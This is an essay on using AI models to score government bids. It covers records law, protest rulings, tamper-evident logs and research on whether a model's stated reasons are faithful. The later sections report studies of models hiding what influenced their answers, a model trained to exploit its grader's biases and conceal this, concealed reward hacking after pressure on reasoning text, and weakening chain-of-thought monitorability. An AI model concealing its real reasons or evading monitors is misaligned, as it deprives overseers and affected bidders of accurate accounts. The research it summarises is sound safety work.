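*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 45 questions for researchers who use language models as judges. The questions cover much of the set-up in the table, as well as which models and prompts the researchers tried first, whether testing led them to change the criteria, and why they stopped adjusting. Dated answers to these questions would help an agency show that it had finished adjusting the AI scorer before it opened the bids. But the checklist documents the judging system as a whole,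 so the agency also needs a separate record of what happened to each finding.

The logs need little storage. The text of a 300-page proposal is roughly one megabyte, so even if the agency ran the scorer five times for each of the 120 findings and saved the whole proposal with every request, the files would total about 600 megabytes. Confidentiality is a bigger concern. The logs contain the bidders' trade secrets and prices, so they belong with the other source selection records, under the same access restrictions.

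### Contract files and federal records

Subpart 4.8 of the codified FAR requires a contract file to contain a complete history of the transaction, support the actions the agency took, and supply the essential facts if someone sues. In the rewritten version, *FAR Overhaul*, section 4.101 requires the file to "comprehensively record the transaction history". Sacilotto and colleagues report that nearly all agencies have adopted the overhaul's model deviations, and that the rules proposed in June 2026 also cover Part 4.

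The new Part 4 omits two pieces of the codified subpart that matter for AI logs. One is a list of examples of what a file normally contains, including "source selection documentation". According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the drafters moved best practices for contract files out of Part 4. The other is a sentence in *4.805 Storage, handling, and contract files* (2026) that requires agencies to protect original data from alteration when they transfer, store or retrieve it. The new storage section, 4.309, does not include that sentence. An agency would be unwise to treat either omission as permission to keep fewer records or protect them less carefully.

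The retention periods are the same in both. Agencies keep contracts and related records, including losing proposals, for six years after final payment, and the file of a cancelled solicitation for six years after the cancellation. If there is a protest, they keep the records until it is over or until the ordinary period ends, whichever is later. If the help-desk contract runs for five years and the agency makes the final payment six months later, it has to keep the file until eleven and a half years after the work began. Agencies can destroy extra copies made for administrative convenience once nobody needs them.

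The Federal Records Act also applies. Edwards (2023), in *Evaluator Working Papers and Notes*, explains that regulations under the Act treat a rough note or draft as a record if its creator shared it with other employees for an official purpose, such as comment or action, and it contains unique information that helps explain the agency's decision. A contracting officer may destroy such records only under procedures that the National Archives has approved, and unlawful destruction can be a crime.

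An AI-proposed finding that three panel members read and edited seems to meet both conditions. If the agency ran the scorer 25 times and showed the panel only one output, it is less clear whether the other 24 meet them, since nobody circulated those outputs. But if the agency averaged all 25 to get the score it gave the panel, they are the data behind that score, and keeping them is safer. Edwards advises agencies to say in the source selection plan which documents evaluators will create, how the agency will preserve them and who is responsible. He also recommends getting legal advice before destroying any of them. If the agency uses an AI scorer, the plan should also cover its logs.

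### What GAO and the court receive

Under GAO's protest regulations, an agency has 30 days to file an agency report. The report contains the contracting officer's statement of facts, a legal memorandum and the relevant documents, which can include the solicitation, the protester's and winner's proposals, and all evaluation documents. In the Amentum case, the documents included the questions, the audio recordings, the evaluation team's report and the award decision, so GAO could check the finding about CENTRIXS against the recording. Outside lawyers can normally see the confidential parts if GAO admits them under a protective order, which forbids them to share those parts with their clients.

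If an AI scorer proposed a disputed finding, the agency would find it hard to justify leaving the scorer's output out of "all evaluation documents". It would have a better argument for leaving out a model's search results if the evaluators read the passages it found and reached their own conclusions.

The Court of Federal Claims works from an administrative record, which the government assembles. The record must include the information the agency relied on and any documents that show how it made its decision. Judges add new evidence only if they could not review the decision effectively without it. There is a strong argument that AI logs from the time of the evaluation belong in the record from the start. A new run of the AI scorer after the protest would be new evidence, and either side might have trouble getting it added to the record.

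### Discarded worksheets and AI drafts

GAO and the court disagree about whether an agency may throw away the notes that individual evaluators make before they agree on a report. In the USCIS case, the protester complained that the agency had produced no worksheets or notes. GAO held that no rule requires agencies to keep them, as long as the final documents reasonably explain the agency's judgments. The evaluators' report met that condition because it cited the parts of the proposals that supported its conclusions.

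Keeping only the individual score sheets is not enough. In Intercon Associates (2006), GAO found that a brief record made up of the evaluators' initial score sheets, with no consensus report, did not adequately support the evaluation. An agency that kept every AI output but no agreed reasons from the panel would be in a similar position.

The U.S. Court of Federal Claims took a stricter view in *Pitney Bowes Government Solutions, Inc. v. United States* (2010). Pitney Bowes had lost a $160 million mail-handling contract at the Department of Justice. It alleged that the head of the evaluation panel favoured the winner's team because she had once worked for a company owned by a man who was now an executive at the winner's subcontractor. The contracting officer had ordered the three evaluators' individual score sheets destroyed once the consensus report was ready, which he called his standard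 practice.

The court held that destroying the sheets violated subpart 4.8. Without them, it could not tell how much the evaluators had disagreed before reaching consensus, or whether any of them had been biased. It allowed Pitney Bowes to question the contracting officer, the three evaluators and their adviser for up to 90 minutes each, partly to reconstruct the missing scores.

Soon afterwards, the government recovered the sheets from backup tapes. One evaluator had also ignored the order and kept her copies. Pitney Bowes then argued that the recovered files were not genuine, because their metadata named the head of the panel as the author and the last person to save them. The government explained that she had received the other evaluators' sheets by email, renamed them and saved them. Lettow (2010), in *Pitney Bowes Government Solutions, Inc. v. United States*, accepted the files because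 Pitney Bowes had not shown that she had changed anything else. The sheets the contracting officer had tried to destroy were some of the best evidence that his panel was fair, because they showed that, of the three evaluators, the head of the panel had given Pitney Bowes its highest score and the winner its lowest.

An agency cannot excuse missing records by saying it did not expect a protest. Allegra (2013), in *Laboratory Corporation of America v. USA*, rejected that argument from two agencies because the FAR requires them to keep a file in case of litigation. The judge imposed a sanction because the General Services Administration failed to maintain the full record.

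The Pitney Bowes ruling also suggests which AI drafts resemble worksheets. Pitney Bowes did not complain about the loss of the evaluators' three drafts of their consensus report. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a bidder had unsuccessfully demanded drafts of documents whose final versions were already in the record. If the panel scoring D's proposal writes its own reasons and asks a model to tidy the prose, the tidied versions are drafts of that kind. But if the model reads the proposal and suggests a weakness, it has produced a separate assessment, like a worksheet, and the panel's report may not show how far the panel departed from it.

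The comparison is imperfect because the AI scorer is not a panel member and its suggestion is not a vote. The agency could argue that a suggested score of 4 has no more standing, once rejected, than an unhelpful search result. But lost AI output can be harder to replace than a lost worksheet. A lawyer can ask an evaluator what score she gave and why, whereas nobody is likely to remember the wording of 120 generated findings, and a new run might produce different ones.

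Some contracting staff oppose keeping worksheets because early notes contain misunderstandings that a protester's lawyer could exploit. AI drafts would contain many more of them. The risk is real but seems modest. In one case Edwards describes, Accenture pointed to weaknesses that appeared in evaluators' notes about the winner but not in the final report. GAO rejected the argument because the evaluators had discussed each presentation right after it and signed the agreed report. Edwards also found 62 GAO decisions since 1989 that mention evaluators' notes or working papers, and only six of them sustained the protest on any ground. Most protests that reach a decision fail anyway, so this count doesn't prove that notes help agencies, but it gives little support to the fear that they do much harm.

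GAO has also held that evaluators' individual ratings often differ from the final ones, and that a consensus evaluation is meant to reconcile them. The ruling appears in a collection on WIFCON, a federal contracting website. A difference between the AI's 4 and the panel's 6 therefore isn't an error in itself, but the agency needs to record why the panel gave a 6 and, ideally, what the model got wrong.

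### A tool whose output "is not saved"

US Special Operations Command took the opposite approach in the notice described earlier. According to Burr & Forman, the command told bidders that its AI tool is "an output-only system" and that "any generated report data is not saved". Burr & Forman asks how a losing bidder could then test the tool's first look at its proposal.

The policy may have a good reason behind it, since a tool that stores nothing is less likely to leak one company's secrets to another. The statement may also describe only the tool, leaving evaluators free to copy its output into the contract file. Doing so would solve most of the problem.

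If they don't, the command takes a risk. When an evaluator adopts a weakness that the tool suggested, the tool's text may well qualify as a federal record, particularly if colleagues saw it too. At GAO, the command could still win if its final report cites the proposals and explains its conclusions, as USCIS's did. In court, a bidder could cite Pitney Bowes and ask to question the evaluators about the tool's output.

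The missing output could hurt the command even if nothing went wrong. Suppose the tool suggested five weaknesses in a proposal and the evaluators rejected three after reading the proposal themselves. That would be good evidence of independent judgment, and the command would have thrown it away. The agency can protect bidders' secrets by storing the output on its own secure system and forbidding the vendor to keep a copy.

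### When the provider retires the model

Most agencies would use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Providers retire old models to free those computers for new ones. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. GAO can take 100 days to decide a protest, and a court case or a new evaluation can follow. The model that scored D's proposal might therefore be retired before anyone rules on the result, and it almost certainly will be before the contract file's retention period ends.

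Losing access to the model matters little if the AI only suggested findings that the panel checked, because a reviewer can judge the panel's reasons without running the model again. But if the AI determined the score, nobody can test what caused it once the model is gone.

An agency should ask how long the provider will keep the model version available, and run any tests it might need while it still can. If it swaps B's and D's names during the evaluation and saves all the outputs, it will still have the evidence after the model is withdrawn.

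The more durable option is an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the numbers that make it work. The agency can archive those numbers along with the software that runs the model, the settings and a description of the hardware. An expert could then rerun the AI scorer years later under a protective order. If the software always adds numbers in the same order and the hardware matches, the expert might reproduce the original output exactly. In their checklist, Chehbouni and colleagues similarly ask anyone using a proprietary model whether they offer an open-source alternative.

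Using an open-weight model has drawbacks. The files for a large model can take up a terabyte, and running it requires expensive equipment and people who know how to use it. It may also be less accurate than the best hosted model, so the agency would be giving up some accuracy to make the scoring easier to audit. An open-weight model that passes the accuracy test is probably still the better choice when the AI's scores can eliminate a bidder. Being able to rerun the model years later is worth much less if the tool only finds passages.

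An archived model doesn't replace the logged output, because running the model again may not reproduce what the panel read.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A protester may suspect that someone edited the log after the award, much as Pitney Bowes suspected the recovered score sheets. An agency can guard against this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different code, and it should be practically impossible to construct another file with the same one. In a tamper-evident log, each code also depends on the one before:

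h_n = H(h_{n−1}, entry_n)

H is the function that calculates the code, and h_n is the code for entry n. If someone changes the AI's score in entry 40 from 6 to 7, the codes for that entry and all later entries no longer match.

A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the agency should send the latest one each day to someone outside the evaluation, such as its records officer, who can later compare it with the log. The method also can't reveal a run that nobody logged, though comparing the number of logged requests with the provider's usage records would help to catch one. It shows only that the text has not changed, so it can't show whether a finding is true.

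NAVWAR, the US Navy's information warfare systems command, already requires "tamper-evident logs of user prompts, generated outputs, and source documents" in a call for an AI system that answers questions from documents. The same requirement would suit a tool for evaluating bids.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The EU planned to apply these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

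Evaluating tenders is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include systems that decide on admission to education, mark students' work, select job applicants, or assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits. An examination board that uses an AI scorer would therefore normally have to keep logs under the Act, but a ministry that uses the same model to score bids for a help desk would not. The Commission can add uses to the list, within limits.

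Even for a covered system, six months of logs could be too little, because a court case over a scored competition may last longer. The Act's logging rules are also meant mainly for detecting risks and monitoring how a system performs, so a log that satisfied them might not show why a panel changed a 4 to a 6. For most public contracts, the EU's 2014 procurement directive sets a stricter duty. It requires buyers to keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage, for at least three years after the award.

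## Whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones

An AI scorer produces a lot of text that looks like an explanation. The log for Company D's score of 6 may include two pages in which the model reviews the handover plan, mentions that D names no manager, and settles on a number. An evaluator who has to justify the 6 may be tempted to file those pages as the reason for it.

How much the model's stated reasons prove depends on whether they are faithful, meaning that they name what actually produced the score. They can describe D's proposal accurately and still be unfaithful, for instance if D would have scored higher under another company's name.

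### What an evaluator might file

The model writes its chain of thought before the score, so the reasoning is part of its input when it picks "6" and can affect the number. But the proposal is also part of its input, so D's plain style can lower the score directly, even if the reasoning never mentions style.

Several large providers, including OpenAI, return only a summary of the chain of thought, usually written by a second model. The summary may leave out an important remark, such as that D looks too small for the job, and neither the agency nor D's lawyers can check the summary against the original. The experiments below mostly used full reasoning text or short rationales, so they don't measure how much more a summary loses.

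A rationale is the short explanation the model writes for the reader. If the prompt asks for the score before the rationale, the rationale can't have influenced the score, and the model generates text that fits the score it has already picked. The AI scorer in the running example writes its finding before the score, which is the better order. A rationale from a new request a week later is the weakest evidence of what caused the score, because the model has no memory of the first run.

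| Text | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | What the model had written down when it picked the score | That those points affected the score, or that nothing else did |
| Provider's summary | Roughly what the chain of thought covered | That the chain of thought lacked something the summary lacks |
| Rationale before the score | Which grounds the model had stated when it picked the score | That the score rests on those grounds |
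| Rationale after the score | That someone could defend the score, if an evaluator confirms the facts | What led the model to the score |

### Changing one thing and reading the reasons

Researchers test faithfulness by changing one thing in the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention the change. Suppose the engineer suspects that D's plain style is lowering its score. A colleague rewrites D's handover plan in B's style without changing any commitment, and the engineer runs the AI scorer 50 times on each version. D gets a 6 or lower in 40 of the 50 runs with its own wording, and in 25 with B's. The engineer reads the reasoning from the 40 low-scoring runs with D's own wording and finds a comment on the writing in two of them.

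Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology to calculate the smallest share of answers that a feature must have influenced:

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

p_with is the rate of low scores with D's own style, and p_without is the rate without it. R is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%, or 15 of the 40 low scores. The stated reasons mentioned the writing in only two runs, so in at least 13 they left out something that affected the score.

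Nobody can tell which 13. Bürger and colleagues explain that such an experiment describes the model's answers as a group and cannot establish what influenced any one of them. D could use it to show that the AI scorer tends to mark down D's style, but not that this happened in the one output the panel read. The agency can't rule that out either.

A clean result also covers only the features that the engineer changed. If rewriting a proposal's style doesn't change its scores, they may still depend on the company's name or the proposal's length.

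### Hints that models followed without mentioning them

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 sets of reasoning tasks and nudged the models towards a wrong answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the nudged answer, and only one mentioned the nudge.

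Those models wrote short explanations because the prompt asked them to. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, might have disclosed more of what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking each question with and without a hint. They used six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

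The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. An evaluator should therefore not take a long, careful explanation as a sign that the explanation is complete.

A hint in a quiz is an artificial case, and a model can follow one without reasoning. Scoring a staffing plan takes more work, and D's proposal contains no hint about the right score. Evidence from models that judge other people's texts is more relevant to bid scoring.

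### The same test on models used as judges

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. Some pairs were factual answers and others were short stories. They attached an invented label to each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and asked again. They ran 100 comparisons for each arrangement at temperature zero.

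The table gives some of the results. The shift is the change in how often the model chose the first text after the labels were swapped.

| Labels | Model and texts | Shift, in percentage points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |
| New or old | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 32 | 57% |
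| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 3 | 46% |

The last row shows the opposite error. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity although it had almost no effect on the choice, so a stated reason may have had no influence on the decision. Averaged over all models and labels, the shifts were larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18), and the models mentioned the labels less often for stories (2% against 10%). Many procurement criteria require an opinion about quality, so they are more like the stories.

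These models are old. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reason, so the reasons could not have shaped the verdicts. The labels were far more blatant than anything in a normal bid.

A second study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems. It tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, for which the models gave their reasoning. A model suggested features that might matter, and software produced two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The researchers reported a feature if it flipped decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and if the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the applications where the decision flipped.

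Two of the features they found concern how an applicant writes. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often, and a smaller Gemma model approved them 3.3 points more often. Three models favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English. These effects are small, and a loan application is much shorter than a proposal, but preferences of this sort would hurt a bidder like D.

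Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's ratio of debt to income. It approved the other, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An official who checked either explanation against the file would have found the ratio correct.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on a model instructed to secretly favour or penalise certain features, and it caught 85% of these biases. The method's weak point is the rewriting, because a change meant to affect only tone may also affect content. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate features for problems like this, and some flawed ones may have passed. An agency that uses the method should have a person read the altered passages.

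### Reasoning that the model could not do without

One possible defence of reasoning text is that it misstates the model's reasons only on easy tasks. If a model can reach the answer without writing anything, its chain of thought may just rationalise a decision it has already made. On this view, written steps that the model needs to reach the answer should show how it got there.

Bürger and colleagues tested this on hard problems, counting a chain of thought as necessary if the model reached the answer less than 1% of the time without one. In a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never cited either in their reasoning. Both may be good grounds for a diagnosis, so the models weren't necessarily reasoning badly, but their written reasoning was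 incomplete.

A model might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values into familiar units but account for the patient's age in a single unwritten step. Similarly, an AI scorer may need to write out its arithmetic to add up the staff hours in D's tables, while its impression of D as a little-known company affects the score without being written down. An agency can rely on the written arithmetic as a record of how the scorer added the hours, and it can check the sums.

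### Newer models can do more without writing it down

Progress in AI has not solved this problem, and two recent reports suggest that it is getting worse. One of them, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Further training by reward, or on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

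The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found the same tendency when it tested models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

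Checking whether seven pages name a handover manager is much easier than solving a 40-minute math competition problem. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but a current model can probably answer many scoring questions without writing out its reasoning. An agency that upgrades its AI scorer may therefore get more accurate scores, with written reasoning that reveals less about how the model reached them.

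The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show that an AI scorer would hide its reasons unprompted. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

How the developer trained the model also affects whether its stated reasons are its real ones. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a Google safety document about a small experimental training run that put direct pressure on the model's visible reasoning. The share of cases in which the model exploited a flaw in its grading without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by contrast, describes training that makes reasoning text more informative. An agency usually can't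 see which kind of training its model received, so it has to test the version it uses.

Reasoning text is still worth reading. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only its actions, and leading models can generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way. Auditors will find the text more useful for finding faults in a score than for defending it. If the log contains the sentence "D has probably never run a contract this large", and the solicitation does not ask about contract size, the panel can remove any mention of D's size, rerun the scorer and see what changes. But D's size may have affected the score even if the log contains no such sentence.

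### Timm's argument and the reply to it

David Timm, a lawyer for contractors, argues in a piece for PubKGroup that reasoning traces "do not necessarily relate to the final output". He therefore thinks they probably cannot replace the documented, independent judgment that section 15.308 of the codified FAR requires.

The experiments support the premise, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Even a faithful chain of thought would explain only how a model reached a score, whereas 15.308 requires an official's judgment. In a post for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Tillipman explains that the rule assumes that an official actually deliberates and that a reviewing court can find that official's reasoning in the record. An agency that files the model's two pages has documented the model's work instead of the official's.

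The natural reply is that a rationale becomes the official's own once the official has checked and adopted it. If evaluator 2 confirms that D names no handover manager and decides that this is a weakness, that becomes the evaluator's reason. It would be just as good a reason if D's style had really caused the model's output, because a decision in which the AI only assisted needs a justification, not an explanation of that output. Section 15.308 supports this reply because it lets the official use analyses prepared by others.

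For a single finding, the reply is right and answers most of Timm's worry about faithfulness, as long as the agency can show that the checking and adopting happened.

### When adopting the model's reason is not enough

The reply fails most obviously when nobody checked the finding. The contractor TRAX alleges that a weakness with made-up references to its proposal reached the source selection authority although nobody on the evaluation board had checked it, according to an account on the law firm Tully Rinckey's website. TRAX also claims that the Army's records did not show whether the winner's strengths came from a person or an AI tool, as Defense One (2026) reported. These are a losing bidder's allegations, and GAO considered the mistaken weakness harmless. But an agency that can't tell who wrote a finding will struggle to show that an official adopted it.

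Approving a correct list of findings may not be enough either. Yale Journal on Regulation notes that agencies must do more than "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of competing proposals. An official who approves the model's comparison of B and D has to add, or at least consciously accept, a view about which differences are worth paying for.

Crowell & Moring's *Better Late Than Never?* (2024) notes that new analyses an agency performs in response to a protest often fail. If the panel first reads the model's rationale after D protests, it is too late to adopt that rationale as the reason for the original score. An earlier date on the model's output doesn't help, because the relevant date is when a person relied on it.

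If the panel confirms that the manager is missing but accepts the 6 without considering whether it is the right score, the score is still the model's, and the influences left out of its stated reasons matter again.

Biased scoring is hardest to notice when all the stated reasons are true. Suppose B's and D's proposals each have six real faults of similar importance, but the AI scorer is biased against D's writing style. It reports five of D's faults and two of B's. The panel checks all seven, finds evidence for each, and adopts them as its own. Every sentence in the record is accurate, but D looks much worse than B because of its style. The religious sentence in the loan applications had a similar effect, since the debt ratio was correct both times and only the weight the model gave it changed.

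Checking the model's reasons can't reveal this, because the problem is in what the model left out. Before the panel agrees either rating, it has to check B's proposal for each fault the model reported in D's, and D's for each fault the model reported in B's. This check would still miss a fault that both proposals share and the model reported in neither, but such a fault would not favour either company.

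## Whether looking inside the model can explain a score

An AI scorer's written reasons may leave out whatever lowered Company D's score, so an engineer might look for the cause inside the model. A language model passes text through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The last layer's activations set the probabilities of "6", "7" and the other scores. Anyone who has the model's files can record these numbers. Interpreting them is harder, because they come from training and nobody assigned them meanings.

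*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) warns against confusing three claims: that a model's activations contain some information, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. In dozens of models that judge text, the paper shows that the activations contained useful information and that editing them could change verdicts. It does not settle whether the models had used the information, which is what D would want to know about its score of 6.

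### Dividing a score among passages

Feature attribution divides a score among the parts of the input. A popular version, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the n passages of a proposal, which form the set N. The share of passage i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

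where v(S) is the average score when the AI scorer sees only the passages in S. The formula takes every combination of the other passages, measures how much the score changes when passage i joins it, and averages the changes. The weights make every order of adding the passages count equally.

Suppose Company B names its handover manager on page 40 and again in an appendix. The engineer tries all four combinations:

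| What the AI scorer sees | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither passage | 5.0 |
| Page 40 only | 6.8 |
| The appendix only | 6.6 |
| Both | 7.0 |

Page 40's share is ½ × (6.8 − 5.0) + ½ × (7.0 − 6.6) = 1.1 points. The appendix's share is ½ × (6.6 − 5.0) + ½ × (7.0 − 6.8) = 0.9 points. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 5.0 to 7.0.

This method works with a hosted model, because the engineer only has to run the scorer. But ten passages have 1,024 combinations, and running each one 25 times would take 25,600 requests, so software usually tests a sample of the combinations. Some other attribution methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The engineer needs the model's files to compute them.

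The 1.1 points show that page 40 raised the score. They don't show whether the manager's name or B's polished writing was responsible.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. To build one for company size, the engineer would run the scorer on proposals from companies of known size and train the probe to tell large companies from small ones. This requires access to the activations, which in practice means using an open-weight model or getting the provider's cooperation.

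Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 models on a set of paired answers in which the more polished answer was the worse one. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Probes trained on the same models' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that agreement came from length, since a rule based only on length reached about 80%. The probes still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, so the models contained information that could have supported better verdicts.

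But on the two tasks most like bid scoring, in which the models scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes predicted human scores no better than the models' own scores did.

A probe may be more useful as a warning. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added irrelevant cues to answers and measured how seven models' scores changed. A note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered the average score from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, by about 1.6 points on a 10-point scale. Given two altered answers, only one of which had lost at least a point, a simple probe picked out the unfairly marked one about 82% of the time, on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. A language model given only the text was right about 63% of the time. An agency could use such a probe to choose findings for a person to rescore, but it would raise many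 false alarms and miss some biased scores.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can reveal influences that nobody thought of, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to recognisable concepts, while single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

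If a feature labelled "small company" were active while the model scored D, the agency would have reason to check whether the model was using an unstated criterion. The closest published example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Claude that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the software that graded it, and to conceal this. Using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found a feature for those biases. It was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One sign of this training was that the model tended to end poems with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the feature and related ones cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

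The researchers knew what motive to look for, but an agency would not. The features also explained only part of the model's behaviour. Its habit of recommending chocolate in recipes came mainly through other pathways, so a weak result for one feature would not rule out bias.

The absence of a feature is even weaker evidence. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. The idea of a small company could likewise be spread over dozens of features, so an inactive "small company" feature would not show that D's size had no effect.

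### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is meant to show the steps a model takes from input to answer. Ameisen and colleagues first train a replacement for part of the model, built from features that people can label. For a given prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to the others and to the next token. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by arrows, and keep only the most influential parts. They check the graph by changing features in the original model.

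In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step that it didn't write down, and an auditor would like the same kind of evidence for D's score of 6.

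Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers chose their published examples from these successes, so the examples don't show how often the method would work on a disputed score.

One stated limit is especially serious for scoring. The graphs take as given the model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves from one part of the text to another. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A graph of D's score could similarly show a "weak plan" feature leading to "6" without explaining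 why the model relied on page 61 and ignored page 88.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that makes these graphs for popular open-weight models. An agency can't use it to trace a hosted model whose files it doesn't have, and a graph of a different model would be little help.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, concluded that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements. The 2026 work on models that judge text has made progress, mainly by changing the models' activations and measuring the effect on the verdict.

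### Switching features off

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) explains that probes and gradient-based attribution don't change the model's computation, so they can't test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for the output. An engineer can test this with an intervention, which means switching a feature off, strengthening it, or replacing it with its value from another input (patching). If D's average rises from 6.1 to 6.9 when the "small company" feature is switched off, something that feature represents was lowering the score.

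Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, used patching to trace how a mistake lowers a rating. They planted errors such as a wrong name or date in news summaries, and had two small models built for judging text rate the clean and altered versions. They then copied activations from the clean version into the altered one and calculated

effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

If the clean summary gets 4, the altered one 2 and the patched one 3.5, the effect is 0.75, meaning the copied activations restored three quarters of the lost score. In both models, the error showed up in early layers, and the rating formed around layer 25 or 26 of 32.

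This is the closest to an internal account of why a flaw lowered a text's score. But the researchers knew what the flaw was, had a matching text without it, and kept only pairs whose ratings had changed. The engineer could write a version of D's proposal that names a manager, but comparing the two scores would then answer most of D's question without looking inside the model.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced how five open-weight models produce ratings for five kinds of judgment. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and judgment, 200 or fewer internal connections were enough to recover nearly all of the difference between a high and a low rating. The paper also found that the answer format can affect a model's judgment. One model rated two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "No"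 when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues blame the late stage that turns an internal judgment into a particular kind of answer. To test this, they copied activations from a top-rating prompt into prompts that asked for a label such as "Yes" or "No". This changed at least 99% of the verdicts on four of the five tasks in one model, but about 5% or fewer on four tasks in another. An agency therefore can't assume that an explanation from one model applies to another.

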